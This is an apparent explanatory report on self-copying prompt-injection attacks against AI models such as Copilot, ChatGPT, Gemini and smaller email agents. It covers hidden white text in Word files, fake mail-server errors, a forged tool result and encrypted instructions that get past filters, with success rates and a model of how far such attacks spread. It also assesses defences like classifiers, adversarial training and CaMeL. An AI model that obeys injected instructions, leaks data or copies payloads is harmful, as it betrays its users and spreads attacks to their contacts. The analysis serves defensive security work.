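Aim and Radware published their attacks after the vendors had fixed them. Måløy had done the same with his earlier Copilot findings, but he disclosed the Word attack while it still worked. He argues that organisations can't reduce a risk they don't know about, and that this one affects ordinary document work. As a compromise, he described how the attack works but withheld the wording of the hidden text.

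Silence would have kept the idea from some attackers, so "no additional protection" goes a little too far. His description gives a capable attacker a good start because it explains both parts of the prompt and the pretexts that made Copilot cooperate. But self-copying prompts had been public since 2023, and white text is a very old trick. In *AI Worming through Word*, Willison (2026) notes that people already hide white text in job applications, though this was the first he had seen that deliberately copied itself. Attackers mainly learned that the idea works in Word, and because of Microsoft's repairs, they now have to find a working prompt to use it.

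The benefit to defenders is also modest. Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments, and check Copilot's output before sharing it. He concedes that nothing customers do fully solves the problem, and white text is easy to miss in a review. Still, knowing about the attack makes some measures possible. Smith advises companies to keep incoming files apart from approved source material. A company that finds an infected report can also look for every document Copilot wrote from it, instead of deleting only the report. Malwarebytes explains how individual users can turn Copilot off in Word's options.

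The case for publishing seems stronger overall, partly because Microsoft had not said when it would fix the whole class of vulnerabilities. It had taken 144 days, about as long as it took to fix and disclose EchoLeak. The Next Web reports that Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats. Those customers might never have heard about the attack if Måløy had waited for a complete solution to prompt injection.

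### Whether "zero-click" and "worm" fit

The Hacker News says the attack is not zero-click, because every hop needs someone to draft or edit with Copilot. By that standard, EchoLeak would not be zero-click either. Under the definition used here, the answer depends on how the document reaches Copilot. If an employee downloads the attacker's market analysis and attaches it, the attack is at best one-click. If the file is already in OneDrive and Work IQ selects it, the attack counts as zero-click, because the employee is only using Copilot as usual.

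Later infections in the chain come closer to zero-click than the first. Suppose Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, produces the infected first-quarter report, and his colleague Chloe uses it to write the second-quarter report. Chloe has attached a file, but it is a genuine company report that she needs for her work, written by someone she knows, so advice about strangers' documents wouldn't protect her.

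The term "worm" is more debatable. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that the attack can spread on its own, while The Next Web says it does not. Måløy calls it an AI worm that spreads through normal workflows. In computer security, a worm traditionally sends itself across a network, while a virus attaches itself to files and travels when people share them. By that distinction the Word prompt moves like a virus, because Copilot makes the copy but people have to save the report, share it, and use it as a source again. Lis and Smith warn against the term "virus", however, because the prompt doesn't infect the computer or run any program.

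The attack came closer to spreading on its own than any earlier one on a commercial assistant. The prompt entered Copilot's context, and Copilot followed it. Copilot then wrote a working copy into a document that colleagues might use, and followed that copy in a new session. The published description of the second session doesn't mention a different user. A colleague would have the same product and model, so there is little reason to expect their Copilot to behave differently, but the test did not include passing a document from one person to another.

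The hidden text spreads only when someone uses an infected document as a source for Copilot. That may not happen to a quarterly report for three months, and it probably never happens to most documents. By contrast, an email assistant that replies automatically could pass on a prompt in minutes. But companies keep reports for years, so an infected one could still pass on its prompt long after everyone has forgotten the original incident.

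### Emails that steered Copilot in Outlook

Måløy also tested Copilot in Outlook, where messages travel faster than Word documents. Hidden instructions in an external email made Copilot show the wrong times for calendar entries in a daily summary. In another test, Copilot put internal material into a reply to the attacker. He also wrote an email containing a fabricated tool result, and Copilot told the user that the organisation was under cyberattack. By imitating the format of a tool result, an attacker may be able to make a false claim look like the output of real security software.

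The reply is the most useful of these for stealing data. Unlike in EchoLeak, the data leaves in an ordinary email to someone who has written to the victim, so checking web addresses would not detect the theft.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory published on 14 July, rates the flaw as moderate, with a CVSS score of 6.3. Microsoft classes the flaw as tampering, but scored it as causing a high loss of confidentiality and only a low loss of integrity. It also assumed that the attacker already has some privileges, which is odd for instructions that arrive in external mail. If the attacker needed none, the same formula would give 7.1, which counts as high. In the public CVE record, MITRE's *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists no known exploitation and judges that the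 attack cannot be automated.

Unlike the repair to Copilot's memory, this one requires the customer's administrator to turn on Outlook's tagging of external senders. Microsoft's software uses the tag to recognise untrusted mail and isolate it before Copilot processes it. A company that never reads the advisory could easily remain exposed.

Microsoft (2026) has also announced a blunter control, which lets administrators exclude external email from what Copilot uses to answer. A public preview was due in June 2026 and general availability in June 2027. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) explains that the software compares the sender's domain with those the company has accepted as its own, so messages from gmail.com and microsoft.com both count as external. The control would have kept EchoLeak's email away from Copilot, but it would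 also have prevented Ben from asking Copilot what a supplier had written to him.

Both controls apply only to mail from outside the company, so neither would catch hidden instructions that Ben's Copilot put into an email to Chloe. Måløy's Outlook tests did not show Copilot doing this, because its replies went back to the attacker and contained internal material rather than the instructions. In his Word tests, Copilot did copy the instructions into another document, but a person had to pass that document on.

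## Permission to send and the arithmetic of spread

An assistant with permission to send mail could pass on a copied prompt without anyone's help, so a prompt's chance of spreading depends heavily on whether the assistant needs a person's approval before sending. Vendors set the default, and users or administrators can often change it.

### When an assistant has to ask

ChatGPT can send mail from a linked Gmail or Outlook account. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for linked accounts. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT needs approval even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not make changes. "Allow low-risk actions", the default, also lets it make changes that OpenAI considers low-risk. "Allow all actions" removes the approval prompts.

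According to OpenAI, sending an email or invitation, or creating or editing a file, may need extra review. A self-copying prompt would need one of these actions to get from Ben, the wholesaler's buyer, to his colleague Chloe. OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT will ask for approval before every message, though, and ChatGPT sometimes refuses an action instead of asking. In a June 2026 test for TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, ChatGPT displayed a box with the choices Allow and Deny, and the reporter clicked Details to read the exact email before allowing it. Someone who skipped that click might approve a message without noticing a payload quoted at the bottom.

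On a personal account, the approval box may also offer "Always allow", which ends the approval prompts for supported actions. Members of a company workspace don't get that choice, but their administrators can weaken the confirmation step. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, the standard workspace-wide menu omits "Allow all actions", but an administrator can select it for an individual app where OpenAI supports it. OpenAI's own safety checks still apply. Workspace Agents, which companies build on ChatGPT for particular jobs, follow approval settings chosen by the agent's builder.

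Administrators can also switch off an app's write actions altogether. For Outlook, according to OpenAI's *Outlook email and calendar app for ChatGPT*, a company can leave a permission out of the request it approves with Microsoft and keep every action that depends on it disabled.

OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Once a user has set up such a task, a hostile email can reach the model without the user prompting it. If an action needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it, and that review may be the only time a person is involved after setup.

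Google's similar agent, Gemini Spark, can forward and reply to emails, schedule events and edit documents, according to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*. Google designed it to ask before sending communications or modifying the user's data, and it needs confirmation to edit a shared document, spreadsheet or presentation. Google doesn't specify whether Spark can add guests to an event, or whether an invitation counts as a communication. It calls Spark experimental and warns that a scheduled task may complete an unintended action while the user is offline and unable to stop it.

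Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* suggests a task that adds details to a spreadsheet whenever a booking confirmation arrives. This task moves text from an outside email into a file without a new request from the user. If other people have access to the spreadsheet, the rule about shared files should make Spark ask the user first.

The Gemini panel inside Gmail can do less. Google's *Collaborate with Gemini in Gmail* lists drafting emails and creating events on the user's main calendar among the panel's abilities, but not sending emails. Google says administrators can block Gemini's access to other Google apps for a department or group. Its help page for Spark mentions no setting that lets an administrator remove the confirmation.

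Reddy and Gujral wrote in 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own. Måløy has since made it put internal material into an Outlook reply, but his tests don't settle whether it can now send mail or invitations without asking, or whether an administrator could remove a confirmation step.

Confirmation before sending can be optional. 9to5Google reports that Anthropic's Claude, which is not one of these three, can send, reply to and forward Gmail messages. It asks for approval by default, but the user can turn that off.

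### Sixty-three email agents, most of which don't ask

Smaller products are more permissive. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* tested 63 applications that connect a language model to a mailbox and found that 57 carry out mailbox operations without asking the user about each one. The other six require confirmation for sensitive operations.

The attack is an email that imitates a technical message from a mail server, such as a "mailbox full" error. It then describes a plausible fix, which is the action the attacker wants the agent to take. The agent doesn't check with the mail server whether the error is real. Because the fix seems necessary to finish the user's task, the agent doesn't have to choose between the user's request and the attacker's.

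The researchers first measured this on test agents they built with four common programming toolkits. They ran the agents on six models, three American (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three Chinese (DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3.5). The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.5%. The rate ranged from 57.5% with Claude to 85% with DeepSeek. Four older styles of injection, which simply tell the model to do something else, succeeded in 4.6% to 8.1% of trials. When the researchers removed the fake error that disguised their attack, its success rate fell to 23%.

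In a quarter of the trials (120), the email told the agent to send a phishing link to one of the victim's contacts, and the link arrived in 81. In those 81, the agent wrote to another person's mailbox on a stranger's instructions, which is the writing step of spreading. But the message carried a link rather than a copy of the attack, and the researchers report no test in which the contact's agent read it.

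In the 127 failed trials, the agent most often distrusted the fake error or didn't accept the proposed repair. Only 12 ended because the agent asked for confirmation or further authorisation.

For the 63 real applications, the researchers tried to steal a planted email and counted the attempts until one worked. They ran every application on Gmail with each of the six models, then used GPT-5.2 to test compatible applications on ten mail services, including Outlook, Yahoo and QQ. The attack eventually worked in all 870 combinations of application, model and mail service, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the Gmail tests and 1.89 across the services. The figure of 870 appears to count the Gmail tests with GPT-5.2 twice, which would leave 807 different combinations. The paper's main text also doesn't explain how the attack got past the confirmation step in the six applications that have one.

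For a spreading prompt, the relevant figure is the success rate per attempt, not "all 63 hijacked", because an attacker can keep trying but an infected assistant may mail each contact only once. In the Gmail tests, 378 of 696 attempts succeeded, or about 54%. The rate was 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These rates are still high, but they measure only whether an agent followed the email's instructions. The researchers never required an agent to reproduce the attacking email.

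ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were not among the 63 applications. The researchers found those by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, and they could run each one with any of the six models, which the large vendors' own assistants don't allow. An application that calls GPT-5.2 lacks whatever checks OpenAI has built into ChatGPT around the model, including its approval prompts. The results are therefore good evidence about many smaller products and about how these models behave when little else protects them, but they don't give a success rate for ChatGPT.

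### How many new victims each infected assistant makes

A prompt keeps spreading only if each infected assistant infects, on average, at least one more. Epidemiologists call the equivalent figure for a disease its reproduction number, R. For an emailed prompt it is the product of five quantities:

R = n × a × r × f × w

Here *n* is the number of people an infected assistant addresses a copy to, and *a* is the share of them who have connected an assistant to their mail. The chance that such an assistant reads the message is *r*, and the chance that it then obeys and makes a working copy is *f*. The chance that no user or filter stops the new copy from being sent is *w*. The formula follows the five steps, with *r* covering entry, *f* covering compliance and copying, and *w* covering much of writing. An assistant counts as infected once it has sent its own copies.

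Suppose Ben's assistant writes to 20 people. Half of them have a connected assistant, 30% of those assistants read the message, 40% of those obey and copy it, and a quarter of the copies get past the user. All five values are invented to show how the sum works:

20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.3

One infected assistant then leads to 0.3 new ones on average, those lead to 0.09, and so on. The series adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 infections including the one the attacker started, so the outbreak dies out almost at once even though the prompt copies itself.

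If the assistants send without asking and nothing else stops the copies, *w* is 1 and R rises to 1.2. Each round of infections is then larger than the last on average, and the spread can sustain itself. If the 20 recipients respond independently, the spread from a single infection still dies out by chance about two times in three, so an attacker would start with many infections.

In this example, R falls below 1 if users stop more than one copy in six at the confirmation step. The attacker can compensate by writing to more people. With *w* still at a quarter, 67 recipients would bring R back to 1. But Ben is more likely to look closely at a request to approve an email to 67 people, so *w* would probably fall as *n* rose.

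Researchers have measured parts of this sum, though not on the assistants that matter most.

| Input | Invented value | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| *n*, recipients | 20 | None; the attacker chooses it, within the mail provider's limits |
| *a*, share with a connected assistant | 0.5 | None |
| *r*, chance of reading | 0.3 | 19.5% to 77.1% in one set of Morris II tests, with small mailboxes |
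| *f*, chance of obeying and copying | 0.4 | Over 90% for the first eleven employees in the Morris II chain; about 54% in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, for obeying only |
| *w*, chance of leaving unstopped | 0.25 | None |

The values for *r* could change quickly. An assistant that searches a large mailbox when its user asks a question may never find a particular email, but a task that runs on every new message will read nearly all of them. Google counters that Gemini does not read emails indiscriminately and works under the user's direction, so *r* for Gemini depends on which tasks people set up.

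The missing data on *w* is the most serious gap, because the two results above differ at the confirmation step. None of the studies described so far recorded how often a person approves an email that contains a copied payload. The quoted-message attack that OpenAI found would probably have a higher *w* than Morris II but a lower *n*, because it travels in replies.

Multiplying averages also leaves out how people are connected. Ben's contacts overlap with Chloe's, so after a few rounds many copies would go to mailboxes that already have one, and R would fall. But people whose employer has bought an assistant for everyone mostly write to colleagues who have it too, so inside such a company *a* could be close to 1. With the other values unchanged and no confirmation step, R would be 2.4.

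### Repairs for everyone at once, and products that differ

During the 1988 Morris worm outbreak, administrators had to clean their own machines. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft run their assistants on their own servers, so they can change them for every customer at once. A change made during an outbreak would lower *f* or *w* everywhere, including in mailboxes that already held the payload.

A repair like this limits the number of rounds. Suppose a round takes a day and the vendor stops the attack after ten. If R is 1.2, each initial infection grows to about 32, counting itself. If each assistant had written to 50 people instead of 20, R would be 3 and the total would be about 89,000, ignoring overlap between contacts. A slow response is tolerable only if R is close to 1.

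Vendors have taken months to fix some of these flaws. OpenAI took 81 days to fix ZombieAgent, and after 144 days modified prompts still got past Microsoft's fixes for the Word attack. Both attacks were reported privately and had no known victims. During a live outbreak, a vendor could use a cruder remedy, such as switching off outgoing mail for all its assistants until it had a better fix.

Differences between products also slow a prompt's spread. If the payload works on only 40% of the connected assistants among Ben's contacts, R drops from 1.2 to 0.48. A prompt written for one assistant would spread best inside companies that use that assistant and much less outside them.

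An attacker might get around this with a payload that works on several models. The fake-error technique worked on all six models in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, but the controlled trials used separately generated emails for each model, so they don't show that one text would work on all of them. A worm can't rewrite itself for each recipient unless the payload also gets the assistant to do the rewriting, and that extra step could also fail.

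The variety of these smaller email agents makes them harder to defend, because no single company can fix them all. The researchers reported their findings to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. The vulnerabilities received 16 CVE numbers, which the researchers withheld because the vendors had not fixed the flaws by publication. An outbreak among these agents could outlast one in ChatGPT, even if it reached far fewer people.

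### Miessler's warning

On 18 August 2026, the security writer Daniel Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, described how the first big AI hack might happen. In his scenario, attackers spend months or years collecting email addresses, web forms and messaging accounts that an AI system might read. They wait until most people have connected an assistant to their mail and texts, which he expects in late 2026 or early 2027. By then, he assumes, openly available models will match or surpass GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, and attackers can use them without commercial vendors' restrictions. The attackers prepare several new injections that work on both commercial and open models. Each one sends the victim's data to the attackers and then forwards itself to the victim's contacts.

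Miessler gives no probability. He bases his argument on a race between defences against prompt injection and the growing ability of unrestricted models, and he is pessimistic about the defenders' chances.

Part of the scenario is already in place. ChatGPT and Gemini can start work when an email arrives, and most of the 63 smaller agents act without asking. OpenAI's automated attacker showed that a model can find self-copying prompts once its trainers reward it for finding them. The attackers in Miessler's scenario also use several injections, which would partly overcome the differences between products.

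The waiting attackers are speculation, since Miessler offers no evidence that anybody is holding such a list. He also leaves out the confirmation step. In his final stage the victim's assistant sends the payload on, but ChatGPT and Gemini Spark would normally have to ask the user first. A more capable model could help an attacker write an email that Ben is more likely to approve, but Ben would still have to approve it. Providers can also fix the flaw centrally, which makes a long outbreak less likely, especially in the noisy version Miessler describes, where terabytes of stolen data appear at once and everyone starts changing passwords.

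He also proposes a quieter version, in which the attackers pick fewer targets and use the stolen credentials discreetly. That approach suits ordinary theft better than a worm, because each copy of a worm leaves a message in a recipient's inbox, where somebody may read it.

The size of the attackers' mailing list may matter more than the prompt's ability to copy itself. If a first mailing infected a million assistants and R were 0.3, the prompt's own spread would add about 430,000. Most of the damage would come from emails sent by the attackers, as in ZombieAgent.

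With current settings, a worm seems unlikely to spread through ChatGPT or Gemini by early 2027, because large numbers of people would have to approve its emails. It could more plausibly start among the smaller agents that send without asking, or at a company whose administrator has turned off approval prompts for its mail app, if OpenAI offers that option for mail.

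## Patches and defences, and which of them would stop a copy

Vendors fixed most of these flaws by patching a single attack route, such as a gap in an image filter. Broader defences try to stop a class of attacks at one stage: when the injected text enters the context window, when the model follows it, when data leaves, or when the assistant writes something. Some of these defences work well against theft but would do little against a prompt that copies itself.

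### Filtering and marking what comes in

An assistant's software can screen text for injections before the main model reads it. The usual filter is a classifier trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions.

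Classifiers have trouble detecting injections because they can look like ordinary office mail. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by never mentioning AI. OpenAI says that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, and that detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

A filter may also be unable to read the instructions. *Grok chat history leak*, published by the security firm Adversa AI in August 2026, describes an attack on xAI's assistant Grok. The attacker's web page contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. The content filters couldn't read the instructions because they classify text but don't run code. Grok can run code, so it decrypted the instructions and followed them. Asking Grok to summarise the page was enough to leak a user's chat data, without the user clicking anything. Adversa had told xAI in June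 and could still reproduce the attack on 19 August.

Marking keeps the outside text but labels it. *Spotlighting* puts special tokens throughout the text and tells the model not to trust instructions there. *Prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside text to make the model less likely to lose track of it. With both methods, the model still reads the attacker's words, so the defence depends on the model following the instructions it was given.

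Filters are more useful against a spreading prompt than against a single theft. An attacker can word the first email so that no filter recognises it, but if every copy repeats that wording, the vendor needs only one sample to block the rest. A prompt that reworded itself could avoid this, but the new wording might stop its instructions from working.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

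Their automated attacks work in a loop. A program writes some attack texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to write better ones. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. Two of the defences were aimed at jailbreaks, and the other ten were at least partly meant to stop prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
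|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text | Over 95% success |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% success |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% success |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% success |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% success |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
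| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76% success, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. A low score on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defence will hold. Combining several detectors didn't help either, though Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

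The test conditions favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and, when attacking the classifiers, could see each one's confidence score. An outsider attacking Copilot would not see those scores. The researchers wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. Still, Aim Labs got through Copilot's real defences in about three months without these advantages.

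An attacker has to adapt a self-copying prompt before releasing it, because once it is spreading, the same text has to work in the mailboxes of people the attacker knows nothing about.

### Training the model to ignore injections

Google DeepMind has tested Gemini against attacks of roughly that kind. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, looked for single texts that would work across many conversations. They developed each text on invented conversations and secrets, then tried it on 500 new ones. In one scenario the user asks Gemini to summarise an email, and the attack succeeds if Gemini emails the user's passport number to the attacker. In another, the attack succeeds if Gemini writes the number into a calendar event that the attacker shares with the user.

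Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three automated attack methods succeeded on more than 70% of examples in every setting. A highly successful attack text cost less than $10 to produce.

Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on such attacks. The researchers generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools, and inserted attacks that had worked. They paired each with a response that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They left the calendar tool out of the training data to see whether the training would carry over to it.

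The benefit of training carried over only partly. The strongest attack method, TAP, writes its attacks in ordinary language. Its success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email test, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar test. Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens, and its success rate fell from 74.8% to 4.2% in the email test and from 98.6% to zero in the calendar test. The average across all six comparisons dropped from about 89% to 42%. Training helped most against random-looking text, but EchoLeak and the later exploits used plausible sentences.

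Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These had worked 92% of the time on the old model and worked 18% of the time on the new one. The researchers warn that this result alone would have made Gemini 2.5 look much safer than it was. Still, the result suggests that replacing the model during an outbreak could slow a prompt written for the old one, at least until the attacker wrote another.

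Adding a second defence cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. This defence was a warning, placed after the outside text, that told the model not to reveal private information. Shi and colleagues point out that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information, and that the warning may be too closely fitted to their simple tests. It also might not stop a self-copying prompt, which need not reveal anything private.

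These tests covered the model alone, without the other safeguards in Google's products.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that also found the self-copying prompts OpenAI reported in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published on 15 July, explains that the company trained the attacker by *self-play*, with GPT-Red and a group of defending models learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

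Each practice scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. OpenAI put as much computing power into this practice as into some of its largest post-training runs, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on its hardest direct-injection benchmark one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier, and that GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded against it 0.05% of the time. For indirect injection, OpenAI reports only that the model scored above 97% on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. It also says that the model's ordinary abilities did not decline and that it did not simply refuse more often.

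OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on a copy of a published red-teaming challenge, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. In earlier experiments by Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, humans succeeded in all of a subset of scenarios and the automated search in 69% of them. The most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI trained its attacker for this purpose at great expense.

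GPT-Red also attacked a working product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders can't repeat these measurements. GPT-Red also supplied the training examples, so the results partly measure resistance to an attacker the model had trained against. On the day OpenAI published its results, Måløy got his self-copying Word prompt to work on GPT-5.6. One researcher's success doesn't show how often the defence fails, but the model had not trained against his attacks.

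*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports newer OpenAI figures, from October. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections succeeded.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that even 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will keep looking for the 1% that gets through. The sum for a spreading prompt is different, since each copy may get only one attempt. If the chance of obeying and copying (*f*) were 2.87% and the assistants sent mail without asking, the earlier example of 20 recipients would give:

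R = 20 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.0287 ≈ 0.09

Each infected assistant would have to write to more than 230 people to keep the spread going. But 97.13% is an average over the attacks in a benchmark. An attacker would release only the best prompt they had found, and *f* could be far higher for that prompt.

### Closing the way out

Many of the fixes for data theft restrict links and images. OpenAI describes the idea as separating a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the system, from a *sink*, an action that becomes dangerous under that influence. When its Safe Url mechanism detects that information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in the Atlas browser and searches in Deep Research. Google likewise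 uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which addresses Gemini may open.

An email's wording can't change a fixed rule, but attackers can still exploit cases its designers overlooked, such as a permitted domain that relays requests or a series of individually harmless web addresses that together spell out a password.

ChatGPT users can turn on Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting that disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Even this mode didn't prevent the page-preview leak.

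These restrictions would stop ZombieAgent's kind of spread, but not a copy that an assistant puts into a Word report or an email to Chloe.

### Confirmation and limits on sending

Confirmation prompts let a person stop an action the model has chosen before it takes effect. ChatGPT and Gemini Spark have approval prompts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that Atlas has a "Watch mode" in which the user must confirm sensitive actions such as sending messages or making payments. Atlas can also browse logged out, so a hijacked agent has no accounts to misuse.

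Frequent confirmation requests wear people down until they approve everything. Confirmation also works poorly for documents. Ben asked Copilot for the quarterly report, so he would approve creating it, and the file would include the hidden text.

Least privilege works even if nobody is paying attention. An assistant that only summarises mail doesn't need permission to send it, and without that permission it can't email a copy of the injected prompt to anyone.

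OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so ordinary software caps the refund amount. For email, the equivalent would be a cap on how many people an assistant can write to without approval. In the earlier example with no confirmation step, a cap of five recipients instead of 20 would reduce R from 1.2 to 0.3, however persuasive the prompt.

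### Checking the output for copies

Cohen and colleagues' overlap detector, the Virtual Donkey, is the only one of these defences that targets copying, so its detection doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of subject or pretext.

The main weakness of detecting copied text is that legitimate office work also copies text, as when people quote messages in replies or reuse paragraphs from old reports. A strict detector would often flag this work, but one that ignored quotations would miss attacks like OpenAI's personal-trainer example, where the instructions were hidden in a quoted email.

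In one of the defences that Shi and colleagues tested on Gemini, a second model sees the user's request and the assistant's response, but not the outside text, and judges whether the response makes sense. It might well flag a financial report that ends with a block of instructions. But if the response contains a copy of the payload, the second model is exposed to it too.

OpenAI's and Google's accounts of the safeguards in ChatGPT and Gemini don't mention a check for copied text.

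### CaMeL: deciding what to do before reading the email

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to limit the damage an attacker can do after fooling the model. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for an assistant with two language models. The *privileged* model receives the user's request and writes a plan, but is never given emails or documents. The *quarantined* model reads those but can't use any tools.

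In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model turns this into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The address is stored in a variable that the privileged model never reads. If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the program doesn't follow it, because it has no such step and the email can't add one.

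This separates *control* (which actions happen, and in what order) from *data* (the values they use). The email can still corrupt the data, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which would send the reminder to the attacker.

CaMeL therefore tags every value with *capabilities*, which record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Bob's address came from an email, so the program sends the reminder only if the address is already trusted, and otherwise asks the user. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that merely permits email, where an injected prompt could still send out data in a plausible message.

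CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain its policies, and that users may tire of approval requests. Nikolaou and colleagues add that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, so it may find only at the last step that a long plan isn't allowed.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialised ones. With CaMeL in every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

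On a separate set of simulated attacks, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the test doesn't show how CaMeL would fare against an attacker who adapted to it.

Every attack that got through used the same gap. One agent read outside text as data, then included it in the instructions it gave to another agent, which trusted them. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and a hostile database entry made the second agent also email the summary to an outsider. The researchers closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. After that, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points.

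Chloe's assistant is less exposed to this gap, because Ben's email reaches it as data, not as a command from its user. If it ran CaMeL, a copied prompt in that email could not make it contact anyone new. The text might still spread, because the quarantined model may write the reply when Chloe asks for one, and the prompt could cause that model to quote the instructions. A policy could block any outgoing text that came from outside mail, but that would also block most replies. Under CaMeL, the copy would move only when people sent each other mail, and it could do little harm. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured hijacked actions, so their figures don't show how often this would happen.

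None of the large assistants is publicly known to work this way. Google says outside content reaches Gemini's planner after the classifiers have scanned it, whereas CaMeL's planner never sees such content. ChatGPT's separate browsing model resembled a quarantined model, but ChatGPT read its summaries, which Tenable used to pass instructions to ChatGPT. The measures Microsoft has described for Copilot, such as classifiers and checks on memory, are also designed for a system in which the main model reads the mail.

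Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. The researchers propose several designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Vendors may find this restriction hard to accept in a product they sell as a general assistant.

### The case for layers

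According to Nolan, OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to find attacks first, using its own automated attackers, and to respond quickly. Shi and colleagues similarly call training necessary but insufficient, because no training set can cover every attack. They want safeguards at every level, including designs like CaMeL around the model, to make attacks harder to carry out and easier to detect.

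Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido told Nolan that automated testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't fix the underlying problem. He said nobody has clearly settled what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. On that view, layered defences give vendors time to fix products they released too early.

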